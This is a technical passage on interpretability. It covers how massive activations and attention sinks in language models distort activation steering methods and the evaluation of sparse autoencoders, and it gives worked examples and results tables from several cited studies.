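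Mao and colleagues switched the effect off at this point in Llama-3.2-1B, using extreme values of a single entry rather than a steering vector. A steering vector that did the same in a model like Llama 2 7B, which fails without its massive activations, could ruin the predictions for reasons unrelated to the vector's concept. The risk is small for methods that steer one middle layer, such as the layer 13 additions by Panickssery and colleagues, and larger for methods that steer every layer, including the earliest.

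### Setting the strength by average norm

A multiplier that suits one layer may not suit another. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) found that hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grow much longer with depth, and they argue that this makes the multipliers of added vectors hard to tune. An analyst might therefore scale the steering vector to the average length of the hidden states at the chosen layer, intending to turn them by about 45 degrees.

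One massive token can spoil this average. In the synthetic example, a text of 100 tokens with one massive token has an average length of

$$\frac{99 \times 19.2 + 3{,}002}{100} \approx 49,$$

which is about 2.6 times the length of an ordinary token. The error depends on the length of the text:

| Tokens in the text | Average length | Relative to an ordinary token | Turn at an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
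| 20 | 168 | 8.8 times | 84° |
| 100 | 49 | 2.6 times | 69° |
| 1,000 | 22 | 1.2 times | 49° |

So an analyst who calibrates on short prompts would steer far more strongly than intended. The root mean square is worse than the plain average, at 301 for the 100-token text. The median length is 19.2 in all three cases, so using it avoids the error as long as most tokens are ordinary. Even at the right strength for ordinary tokens, steering would turn the massive token's hidden state by only 0.4 degrees.

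### Rotation instead of addition

Vu and Nguyen avoid multipliers by rotating hidden states. They choose a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors, where $\mathbf{b}_1$ is the concept direction and $\mathbf{b}_2$ captures how that direction varies between layers. Their method moves the part of the state that lies in this plane to a chosen angle $\theta$ and keeps the rest:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{p} + \|\mathbf{p}\| (\cos\theta\, \mathbf{b}_1 + \sin\theta\, \mathbf{b}_2), \qquad \mathbf{p} = (\mathbf{b}_1 \cdot \mathbf{h})\mathbf{b}_1 + (\mathbf{b}_2 \cdot \mathbf{h})\mathbf{b}_2.$$

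The effect depends on $r = \|\mathbf{p}\|/\|\mathbf{h}\|$, the length of the part in the plane relative to the whole state. Rotating that part by 180 degrees turns the whole state by $2\arcsin r$. An ordinary token with $r = 0.3$ turns by 35 degrees. If the plane does not overlap with the massive dimensions, a massive token with the same ordinary entries has $r = 0.002$ and turns by only 0.2 degrees. Rotation and addition then both leave the massive token almost unchanged.

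If the plane overlaps with the massive dimensions, rotation has a much larger effect. Suppose half of the massive token's length projects onto the plane, so that $r = 0.5$. The rotation can then turn the token by 60 degrees, which might destroy a sink. Adding a vector of length 20 along the overlapping direction would turn it by only 0.3 degrees, because the token's length limits the effect of addition but not of rotation. Adding a contaminated direction is therefore most dangerous at ordinary tokens, but rotating towards one can also be dangerous at massive tokens.

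Vu and Nguyen compute their directions at the final input token, which keeps the first token's massive activations out of the data. Their adaptive variant rotates a state only if its projection onto $\mathbf{b}_1$ is positive. For a fixed BOS state, the sign of this projection is the same in every prompt until an earlier intervention changes the state, so at the first layer where the variant is applied, it rotates BOS either in every prompt or in none.

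The adaptive variant mostly preserved accuracy on general benchmarks when tested at 10-degree intervals around the circle, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy dropped between 160 and 280 degrees. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every state instead, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent, but the two models with 3 billion often produced incoherent text.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, attribute such failures partly to the formula above, which they claim does not preserve length. That claim appears to be mistaken. The formula replaces $\mathbf{p}$ with another vector of length $\|\mathbf{p}\|$ in the same plane, so the total length doesn't change. They treat $\theta = 0$ as leaving the state unchanged, but $\theta$ is a target angle, and setting it to zero points every state's in-plane part along $\mathbf{b}_1$. Their own method rotates each state by a fixed amount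 from its starting angle, which preserves the differences between tokens within the plane.

They also rotate only in layers where the average states of the two classes have projections of opposite sign on the concept direction. The table shows accuracy on 100 mathematics questions from GSM8K, with each method at its most effective setting for steering:

| Model | Unsteered | Addition | Angular | Adaptive angular | Selective |
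|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 64% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 81% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 69% |

Selective Steering clearly preserves ability better than rotating every state in every layer. Addition and Angular Steering have identical scores in all four models, which suggests they were not independent baselines. In Qwen2.5-7B, Dang and Ngo found that the two classes overlap near zero in early layers and separate in the middle ones, so their rule should mostly exclude the early layers and therefore leave the step-up block unsteered. Preserving the massive activations could explain part of the benefit, but testing this would require measuring them during each kind of steering.

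### How steering changes attention to sinks

Steering can change the attention a sink receives even when it hardly changes the sink itself, because ordinary tokens supply the queries. If an intervention adds $\lambda\mathbf{r}$ to a query, the gap between the scores of the sink $s$ and another token $j$ changes by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\, \mathbf{r} \cdot (\mathbf{k}_s - \mathbf{k}_j).$$

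In the earlier example, a sink with a score of 8 gets 97 percent of the attention, and 99 other tokens with scores of 0 share the remaining 3 percent. If steering reduces the gap from 8 to 4, the sink's share falls to 36 percent and the other tokens' share rises to 64 percent. The head, which had been a no-op, now adds a large mixture of value vectors to the residual stream. If steering widens the gap instead, the head may still add very little when a relevant token appears.

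The gap can shrink even if the steering vector contributes nothing directly to the scores. When the vector turns the state by 46 degrees, RMSNorm shrinks the original part to 69 percent of its former length, and the vector makes up the rest of the normalized state. If only the original part contributes to the sink's score, that score falls from 8 to 5.5, and the sink's attention weight falls to 72 percent.

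Adding a steering vector to the residual stream also affects the keys unequally. It changes the normalised states of ordinary tokens, and so their keys, but barely changes the sink's key. If the vector is added after normalisation instead, every token receives the same change. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) proves that the change to the keys then raises all scores of a given query by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. This cancellation fails for ordinary residual-stream steering when one of the keys belongs to a massive token.

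Adding a vector after normalisation also shifts every value vector, including the sink's, by the same amount, so each head's output shifts by that amount wherever the head attends. A head that attends mostly to a sink is then no longer a no-op. Adding the vector to the raw residual stream instead leaves the sink's value nearly unchanged, so a head with 97 percent of its attention on the sink passes on only about 3 percent of the change in the other tokens' values.

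### Attention rerouting and key-orthogonal projection

Luo and colleagues measured how query-space steering, which adds a vector directly to each head's queries, changes attention. They defined each head's focus set as the smallest set of tokens that holds 80 percent of its attention in the unsteered model, and the tail as the remaining tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, the focus set usually contained fewer than 30.

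They applied a vector for power-seeking to ordinary tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a multiplier of 4, and recorded how much attention left the focus set. Across heads and generated tokens, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31 percent of cases and at least 25 points in 10 percent. With a multiplier of 5, the steered model also made a distinctive kind of mistake, wrongly claiming in 11 of 100 mathematics problems that information was missing. One problem stated that a pizza delivery cost 15 dollars, and the model replied that it did not know the cost of the pizza.

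Preventing every change in attention would remove the effect of query-space steering, since it acts only through attention scores. In practice, Luo and colleagues lost most of the steering after removing the directions that accounted for just 20 percent of the variance in the keys. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), instead targets the gap between focus tokens $a$ and tail tokens $b$. For each head, it collects the key differences in a matrix:

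$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{k}_a - \mathbf{k}_b)(\mathbf{k}_a - \mathbf{k}_b)^\top\right].$$

The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which focus and tail keys differ most. SKOP removes the steering vector's components along the top eigenvectors that together account for 90 percent of the total. If the keys differed only along (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Attention can still move between focus tokens, or between tail tokens. Luo and colleagues apply the projection only to the 20 percent of heads where $\mathbf{r}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{r} / \|\mathbf{r}\|^2$ is largest, because the risk of rerouting is concentrated in those heads.

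The table compares SKOP with three other methods in the same model. Another language model scores power-seeking from 1 to 4. The truthfulness score is higher when answers are both true and informative. General ability is the average accuracy on tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
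| Addition to the residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Addition to the attention input | 2.91 | 81.6 | 16.9 |
| Addition to the queries | 2.55 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Addition to the queries with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

SKOP keeps nearly all the steering effect of plain query-space steering and most of the model's ability. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters showed the same trend. The other methods lost ability partly because Luo and colleagues chose the multiplier that maximised steering, without regard to ability, and applied the vectors in every layer. For residual-stream addition, this includes the layers before the step-up block, where a vector at the first position could interfere with massive activations.

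A control rules out the possibility that SKOP works by weakening the vectors. When Luo and colleagues shrank the vectors to the same length as SKOP's without changing their direction, the truthfulness score was almost the same (64.5, against 64.1 for SKOP), but average accuracy on common sense and mathematics was 36 percent, against 63 percent for SKOP. They also applied the removed components by themselves to the high-risk heads, which raised truthfulness by only 1.7 points and lowered ability by 18.4, so much of the damage comes from directions that contribute little to steering.

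Sinks are very likely among the tokens that SKOP protects. Any token with more than 20 percent of a head's attention must belong to the focus set, because the other tokens together hold less than 80 percent. Gu and colleagues found that the first token receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average in 99 percent of the heads of Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model used here. In a head where the sink holds more than 80 percent, the focus set is the sink alone, and SKOP protects exactly the gap between the sink's score and the other tokens' scores. The finding that the average key difference is a dominant direction also fits a sink, because a sink's key hardly varies between texts.

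Luo and colleagues describe focus tokens as those the model relies on for reasoning and retrieval, and do not separate sinks from other focus tokens. The loss of focus they measure could therefore include both heads overlooking relevant content, as in the pizza example, and no-op heads starting to write unwanted output. Recomputing the loss of focus without the sink would show how much each contributes.

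Long texts make both problems worse. Lowering a sink's score from 8 to 7 reduces its weight from 97 to 92 percent with 100 keys, but from 42 to 21 percent with 4,096 keys. The same arithmetic applies to a relevant token among many distractors. Luo and colleagues asked the model to retrieve a fact from a text of 16,000 tokens and used steering to make it put its answers in quotation marks. Accuracy was 98 percent without steering, 73 percent with plain query-space steering and 88 percent with SKOP. They tested only this formatting task in long texts.

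Steering does not always work by moving attention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added refusal vectors to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, then traced which connections between blocks carry the effect. Most of the important connections led to values, feed-forward blocks and the final output, and almost none led to queries or keys. When they held all attention scores at what they were without steering, steering performance fell by only 8.83 percent.

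The two studies don't conflict, because query-space steering can only act through attention scores. Cheng and colleagues measured refusal, not general ability, and residual-stream steering could produce refusal through the values while damaging general ability partly by changing the attention scores. Measuring accuracy on mathematics or retrieval with the attention scores held fixed would test this. If accuracy recovered and refusal stayed the same, the change in attention would be a side effect that can be removed.

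### Steering one position or a short span

Some methods change only a few positions. Activation addition, an early example from 2023, adds the difference between two prompts' hidden states at the start of the sequence. If both prompts begin with the same BOS token, the difference at that position is zero, so the method changes only later positions. If they begin with ordinary words that acquire massive activations, the difference between the two first hidden states may lie mostly along the massive direction. Adding it to another first token with massive activations would then mainly change the length of that token's hidden state, and RMSNorm removes that change.

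A change at an ordinary token can affect all later ones, because they can attend to its key and value. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use this to connect steering with prompting. They ask when a change to an existing token $n$ can have the same effect on a head as adding a prompt token $p$. Let $a_j$ be the exponential of token $j$'s score, so that the head's output is $\sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j / \sum_j a_j$. The output stays the same if token $n$ takes over both roles:

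$$a_n' = a_n + a_p, \qquad \mathbf{v}_n' = \frac{a_n \mathbf{v}_n + a_p \mathbf{v}_p}{a_n + a_p}.$$

If $a_n = 2$ and $a_p = 6$, and the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the changed token needs a weight of 8 and the value (0.25, 0.75). One vector that achieves this is

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{a_p}{a_n + a_p} (\mathbf{h}_p - \mathbf{h}_n) + c\,\mathbf{z}, \qquad W_V \mathbf{z} = 0.$$

The first term produces the required value. The second does not change the value, and the analyst chooses $c$ to give the required score. This requires a direction $\mathbf{z}$ that affects the score but not the value.

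The match is exact for one query and one head, with all other hidden states held fixed. For other queries, Zhu and Zhu prove an upper bound on the error, and this bound grows with the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact. Their proof leaves out normalisation and position encoding, but measurements in OLMo 3 7B, which has both, showed the same pattern. The match also tended to worsen with more prompt tokens or steered tokens.

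Normalisation matters most at a massive token. Turning a hidden state of length 3,002 by 46 degrees takes a steering vector of length 3,130, and a vector of length 20 would barely change the token's key or value. A large enough vector added at the first token could affect every later token, but it would probably also disrupt the attention sinks.

Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering adds the vector at the final prompt token, continues for a few tokens at most, and then stops. It leaves the start of the text unsteered. If the final prompt token is a newline or marker with massive activations, steering only that token should have very little effect at ordinary strengths.

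Zhu and Zhu tested the method on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were safety, sentiment, politeness and two formatting rules for mathematical answers. Steering one or five tokens often gave much of the control of steering every generated token and generally preserved more of the models' ability, though steering every token gave stronger control in some cases. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Steering worked better than prompting for safety and for plain-text answers, which go against the models' habit of boxing answers. The effect on format appeared only after a stretch of reasoning, well after the steering had ended.

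A stronger vector can partly make up for a shorter span. To match the effect on a head of adding $\lambda\mathbf{r}$ at a set of positions $S$, Zhu and Zhu derive the strength needed at a single position $j$:

$$\beta^* = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

In OLMo 3 7B, this strength gave the smallest average error of those they tried. The formula assumes that steering changes the value at each position equally, which is wrong if $S$ includes a sink with massive activations. Suppose the sink has 97 percent of the attention, the other steered tokens have 3 percent, and token $j$ has 1 percent. The formula then gives $100\lambda$, but about $3\lambda$ would be right because steering hardly changes the sink's value. Their comparison starts at the final prompt token, so it excludes a sink at the start of the prompt.

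It is unclear how such a brief intervention keeps its effect. Later tokens can attend to the changed key and value, but also to the words the model generated because of the steering. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and a refusal followed. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations. An analyst could distinguish them by keeping the generated words, recomputing all hidden states without the steering vector, and checking whether the behaviour continues.

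## How sparse autoencoders and their evaluation are affected

Probes and steering vectors each concern a concept that the analyst chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled hidden states. It turns each hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of directions:

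$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) + \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the training data and each direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ has length 1. ReLU sets negative coefficients to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. A direction together with its coefficient is called a feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. Training minimises the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one interpretable property of the text.

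Analysts commonly use two scores. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the quality of the reconstruction,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2},$$

and the variance explained is 1 minus this fraction. To measure the importance of a single feature, the analyst sets its coefficient to zero, lets the model continue from the altered reconstruction, and records how much the prediction loss rises.

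Massive activations distort both scores. The main evidence comes from one recent preprint, in which Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, with at most 64 active per token. For most models they trained five autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, though some experiments used three and Llama-3.1-70B had two.

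### Why variance explained looks too good

Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, which ranges from 70 to 99.9 percent in these models. The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Dividing each part by the variance in its own subspace gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

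where "content" means everything outside PC1. An autoencoder that minimises squared error gains most by getting PC1 right, so the first term is tiny. In the nine models where Delisle and Tan measured it, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Without that term,

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}.$$

The paper calls this ratio the dominance factor. It is 10 if PC1 holds 90 percent of the variance and 100 if it holds 99 percent. The measured ratios matched the formula to within 0.2 percent.

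| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

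The Qwen autoencoders explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but miss a third of the content. Ranking the models by the usual score is also misleading. By that score, Qwen has the best reconstruction in the table and Gemma-2-9B the worst, but outside PC1, Qwen's is the worst and Gemma-2-9B's is better than four of the others.

The autoencoders still learn something about the content. Principal component analysis with 64 coefficients leaves 59 percent of Qwen's content variance unexplained, or 47 percent with the best 64 components for each token.

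### Many sets of features rebuild PC1 equally well

Suppose a massive token's hidden state, after subtracting the mean, is (3000, 0, 0), with PC1 as the first axis. One feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and coefficient 3,000 reconstructs it exactly. The two features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), with coefficients of 2,500 each, also reconstruct it exactly, because their first components add up to 3,000 and their second components, +2,000 and −2,000, cancel. The pair (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) also works, as do infinitely many others. TopK limits only the number of active features, so the training objective doesn't favour any of these solutions over the others.

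Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned features tiles. They found 38 to 106 tiles in each model, about 1 percent of the features in use. At massive tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more), which left almost no capacity for anything else.

Removing one tile does great damage because it breaks the cancellation. Without the first feature of the pair (0.6, ±0.8, 0), the reconstruction becomes (1500, −2000, 0), which points 53 degrees away from PC1. Removing only that feature's part along PC1 gives (1500, 0, 0), which has the right direction, and the next block's normalisation discards the error in length. Delisle and Tan's measurements fit this explanation. When they removed only the parts at right angles to PC1 from the 50 most important features, one feature at a time, the summed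 damage was between 71 and 107 percent of the damage from removing the whole features. A tile's high importance therefore mostly reflects how one autoencoder happened to assemble PC1, and is weak evidence about the concepts the model uses.

### Important features that do not recur

If two training runs build PC1 from different tiles, their most important features will differ. Features also vary between runs for other reasons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They paired the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder weights. For a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of 131,000 features were shared.

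Delisle and Tan used the same threshold but compared only the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$. The table gives the percentage of features that recur in another run. The last two columns show two remedies.

| Model | All features | Top 50 by importance | Top 50 after excluding PC1-aligned features | Top 50 after training without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
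| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features have no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. In seven of the ten models, the most important features are less likely than random ones to have a match. The effect is milder in Llama-3.1-8B, where 39.5 percent of the most important features have no match, or 56 percent if the ranking covers only the 1,500 features with the largest activations. The Gemma models, where the first principal component (PC1) is least dominant, do not show the effect.

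Two further tests connect the inversion to tokens with massive activations. GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first position, and leaving that position out of the importance ranking raised recurrence from 5.5 to 70 percent without retraining. In Pythia-1.4B's last layer, where the first principal component accounts for just 11 percent of the variance, 96 percent of the top 50 features recurred.

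The result depends partly on how the analyst removes a feature. Setting a coefficient to zero is a drastic change for a tile. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero coefficient with another nonzero value of the same feature, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred. A tile probably has nearly the same coefficient at every first token, so the swap leaves the cancellation intact. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was only 27.5 percent, so changing the ablation method does not solve the problem in every model.

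### A penalty on large coefficients

Tiles need larger coefficients than a feature that points straight along PC1. In the example above, the aligned feature needs 3,000 and each pair needs 5,000 in total. A penalty on the sum of coefficients should therefore make the solution less arbitrary:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \beta \sum_j z_j.$$

Delisle and Tan tested this in GPT-2 with five runs at each setting. At $\beta = 0.3$, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while the number of active features and the content error changed by less than 1 percent.

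The test supports the claim that the objective causes the instability, but not the simple example's prediction that a single aligned feature would replace the tiles. The number of partly aligned features grew from 65 to 1,307 per run, and 72 percent of them recurred, up from 3 percent. These features still made up 73 percent of the top 50. The penalty seems to make different runs settle on the same tiles. It failed in a separate set of GPT-2 runs with clipped gradients, where it switched off nearly all features.

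Initializing one feature along PC1, without a penalty, reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised recurrence to 68 percent. But it raised the content error from 14.9 to 16.5 percent, so features that recur more often do not guarantee better reconstruction.

Results from other types of autoencoder fit the explanation. Autoencoders that use ReLU and penalise the coefficients directly had recurrence rates of 95 to 100 percent among the top 50 in all eight models tested. Paulo and Belrose had also found such autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. The inversion appeared in BatchTopK autoencoders, which apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and in a JumpReLU variant with scheduled thresholds.

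### Removing PC1 before training and adding it back

Delisle and Tan propose a repair they call bypass. It subtracts the PC1 part of each centred state, trains the autoencoder on the remainder, and restores the exact PC1 part afterwards:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}} = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) - c\,\mathbf{v}_1, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j + c\,\mathbf{v}_1, \qquad c = \mathbf{v}_1 \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

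The last step matters when the reconstruction goes back into the model, because the model's predictions depend on its massive activations. Fixing PC1's coefficient at its mean raised the prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Bypass raised recurrence among the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 percent in every model with the inversion. It reduced the content error by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 1 to 5 percent in the other models. Replacing hidden states with their reconstructions then did 44 percent less damage to predictions in Qwen and 1 to 11 percent less in the other models. Part of the gain comes from the extra coefficient $c$. With 63 sparse coefficients plus $c$, 99 percent of the improvement in content error remained in Qwen, and 68 to 80 percent remained in three smaller models.

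Bypass does not correct the total-variance score. Because it restores PC1 almost perfectly, the total error is still about $1 - w$ times the content error. Qwen's bypass autoencoders explain 99.98 percent of the total variance but leave 22 percent of the content variance unexplained, so an analyst still has to report the content error separately.

Another remedy needs no retraining, so the dictionary and its reconstruction error stay the same. The analyst ranks only features whose squared cosine with PC1 is below 0.01, which excludes between 0.7 and 3.9 percent of all features. As the table shows, the top 50 then recur about as often as with bypass. Delisle and Tan put the cutoff where the tiles begin, which guaranteed some improvement, but the newly selected features also recurred far more often than average, which the cutoff did not guarantee.

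Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With bypass, the rate over all features remained between 44 and 68 percent, so PC1 explains the failure at the top of the ranking but little of the general instability that Paulo and Belrose described.

### Weak and null results on interpretation tasks

Features that recur are not necessarily more useful. Delisle and Tan tested sparse probing, in which a classifier uses only the 20 features most informative about a label. Bypass changed the average accuracy over four text-classification tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. This isn't surprising, because the selection already favours features related to the label and PC1 carries little of the relevant information. A probe on Qwen's hidden states reached 86.2 percent accuracy with the full states, 86.3 percent with PC1 removed, and 38.7 percent with PC1 alone.

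Automated interpretability gave mixed results. One language model described each feature in a sentence, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. For the 100 most important features, bypass improved these predictions in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen. In Pythia-1.4B, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73, and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two language models swapped roles. AUROC fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B, fell slightly in Gemma-2-2B and hardly changed in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, the tiles are active almost only at BOS. Such features are easy to describe, which might explain why the scores were higher with the tiles included.

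Bypass and the exclusion of PC1-aligned features had their clearest practical benefit in editing grammar. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and replaced their coefficients with those from a sentence whose subject differed in number. An edit succeeded if it switched the model between "is" and "are" and a control edit, from a sentence with a different non-subject noun, did not. Edits using features from the ordinary ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. The success rates in these models were 7, 38 and 2 percent after bypass, and 9, 32 and 4 percent after excluding PC1-aligned features. The rate stayed at zero in Pythia-160M and at 64 to 65 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

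### Released dictionaries and crosscoders

Many analysts use dictionaries that others have trained, and for these the gap between total and content error depends heavily on how the developers prepared the hidden states. The median ratio between the two errors was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Gemma 3 models, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. Gemma Scope's ratios were higher in the middle layers, reaching 1.56 in Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's autoencoders rescale each state before encoding it, and one had a ratio of 1.03 in the rescaled space but 10.9 in the original space.

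Qwen Scope's median ratio was 99. Its developers had excluded extreme states from the training data. When Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the evaluation (about 0.8 percent of tokens), the ratio fell to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. A ratio near 1 means only that the score is not misleading. Llama Scope's ratios, for example, are close to 1, yet its dictionaries leave 32 to 44 percent of the content unexplained.

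A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reconstructs two sets of hidden states from one list of coefficients, so that an analyst can compare two layers or two versions of a model. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four such pairs from Pythia-1.4B. One pair was layers 12 and 16, and another was the final model and a checkpoint from about halfway through training. Only 3 to 4 percent of the top 50 features recurred across three crosscoder training runs. Removing PC1 from both inputs raised this to between 83 and 93 percent and cut the content error by about a fifth or more, whereas removing a random direction did not help. Without this correction, a feature that seems to distinguish two checkpoints could be an accident of one crosscoder training run.

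### Dense features aligned with PC1

Researchers have debated whether dense features, which are active at a large share of tokens, are training errors. Xiaoqing Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features active at more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent both directions along a line. In each layer, one such pair reconstructs most of the first principal component (PC1), with a cosine similarity above 0.75. When the researchers removed the dense features' directions from the hidden states and trained a new autoencoder, few dense features appeared, which suggests that they reflect a property of the hidden states.

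This agrees with Delisle and Tan, whose Gemma-2-2B dictionary contains two features closely aligned with PC1 that recur in every run. PC1-aligned features can thus be stable in one model and arbitrary in another. However, the PC1 in the study of dense features may not be the direction of the massive activations, because both features in the pair are active at more than a tenth of tokens, and tokens with massive activations are usually much rarer.

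### Baseline vectors for single tokens

Hidden states also depend strongly on the current token, regardless of context, and many features mostly just indicate which token it is. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, therefore use a lookup table with one vector per vocabulary item and add the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so that the features can mainly represent the rest. According to the blog post *Tokenized SAEs*, autoencoders for GPT-2 generally reach the same prediction loss eight times faster with this table.

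One way to obtain a token's baseline vector is to run the model on BOS followed by that token and read the token's hidden state. BOS puts the token in second position, where its state usually has an ordinary length and reflects the word. Without BOS, the token would be in first position, where almost any token acquires massive activations in many models. The baselines for "cat" and "treaty" would then be nearly the same vector, and far longer than either word's hidden state in ordinary text.

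The difference is large enough that, in GPT-2 and Gemma models, the prompt "BOS plus a fixed random word" gives a vector closer to a token's usual hidden states than the token alone does, even though the prompt does not contain the token. Massive activations may not be the reason in Gemma, since several Gemma models lack them when the input has no BOS. These models also predict very poorly without BOS, so a one-token prompt may give an unrepresentative vector because it puts them in an unfamiliar state.

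## Corrections an analyst can apply to stored hidden states

An analyst can correct many of these distortions in saved hidden states by dropping some tokens or rescaling the vectors. These edits change only the saved copies, so the running model keeps its massive activations. A correction that improves a similarity score can ruin the model's predictions if it is applied inside the model.

### Excluding positions

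The simplest correction is to leave out the tokens most likely to be massive. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when collecting hidden states, and masked them in evaluation too. They also divided all states by one constant so that their average squared length was 1. That division preserves the relative lengths of tokens, so it can't replace the exclusion. In the synthetic example with one massive token per 100, the constant would be 301, and an ordinary state would shrink to a length of 0.06.

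Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 on different sets of tokens to find out when exclusion is enough. The table gives PC1's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model and input | All tokens | Without first position | Without first position and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
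| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

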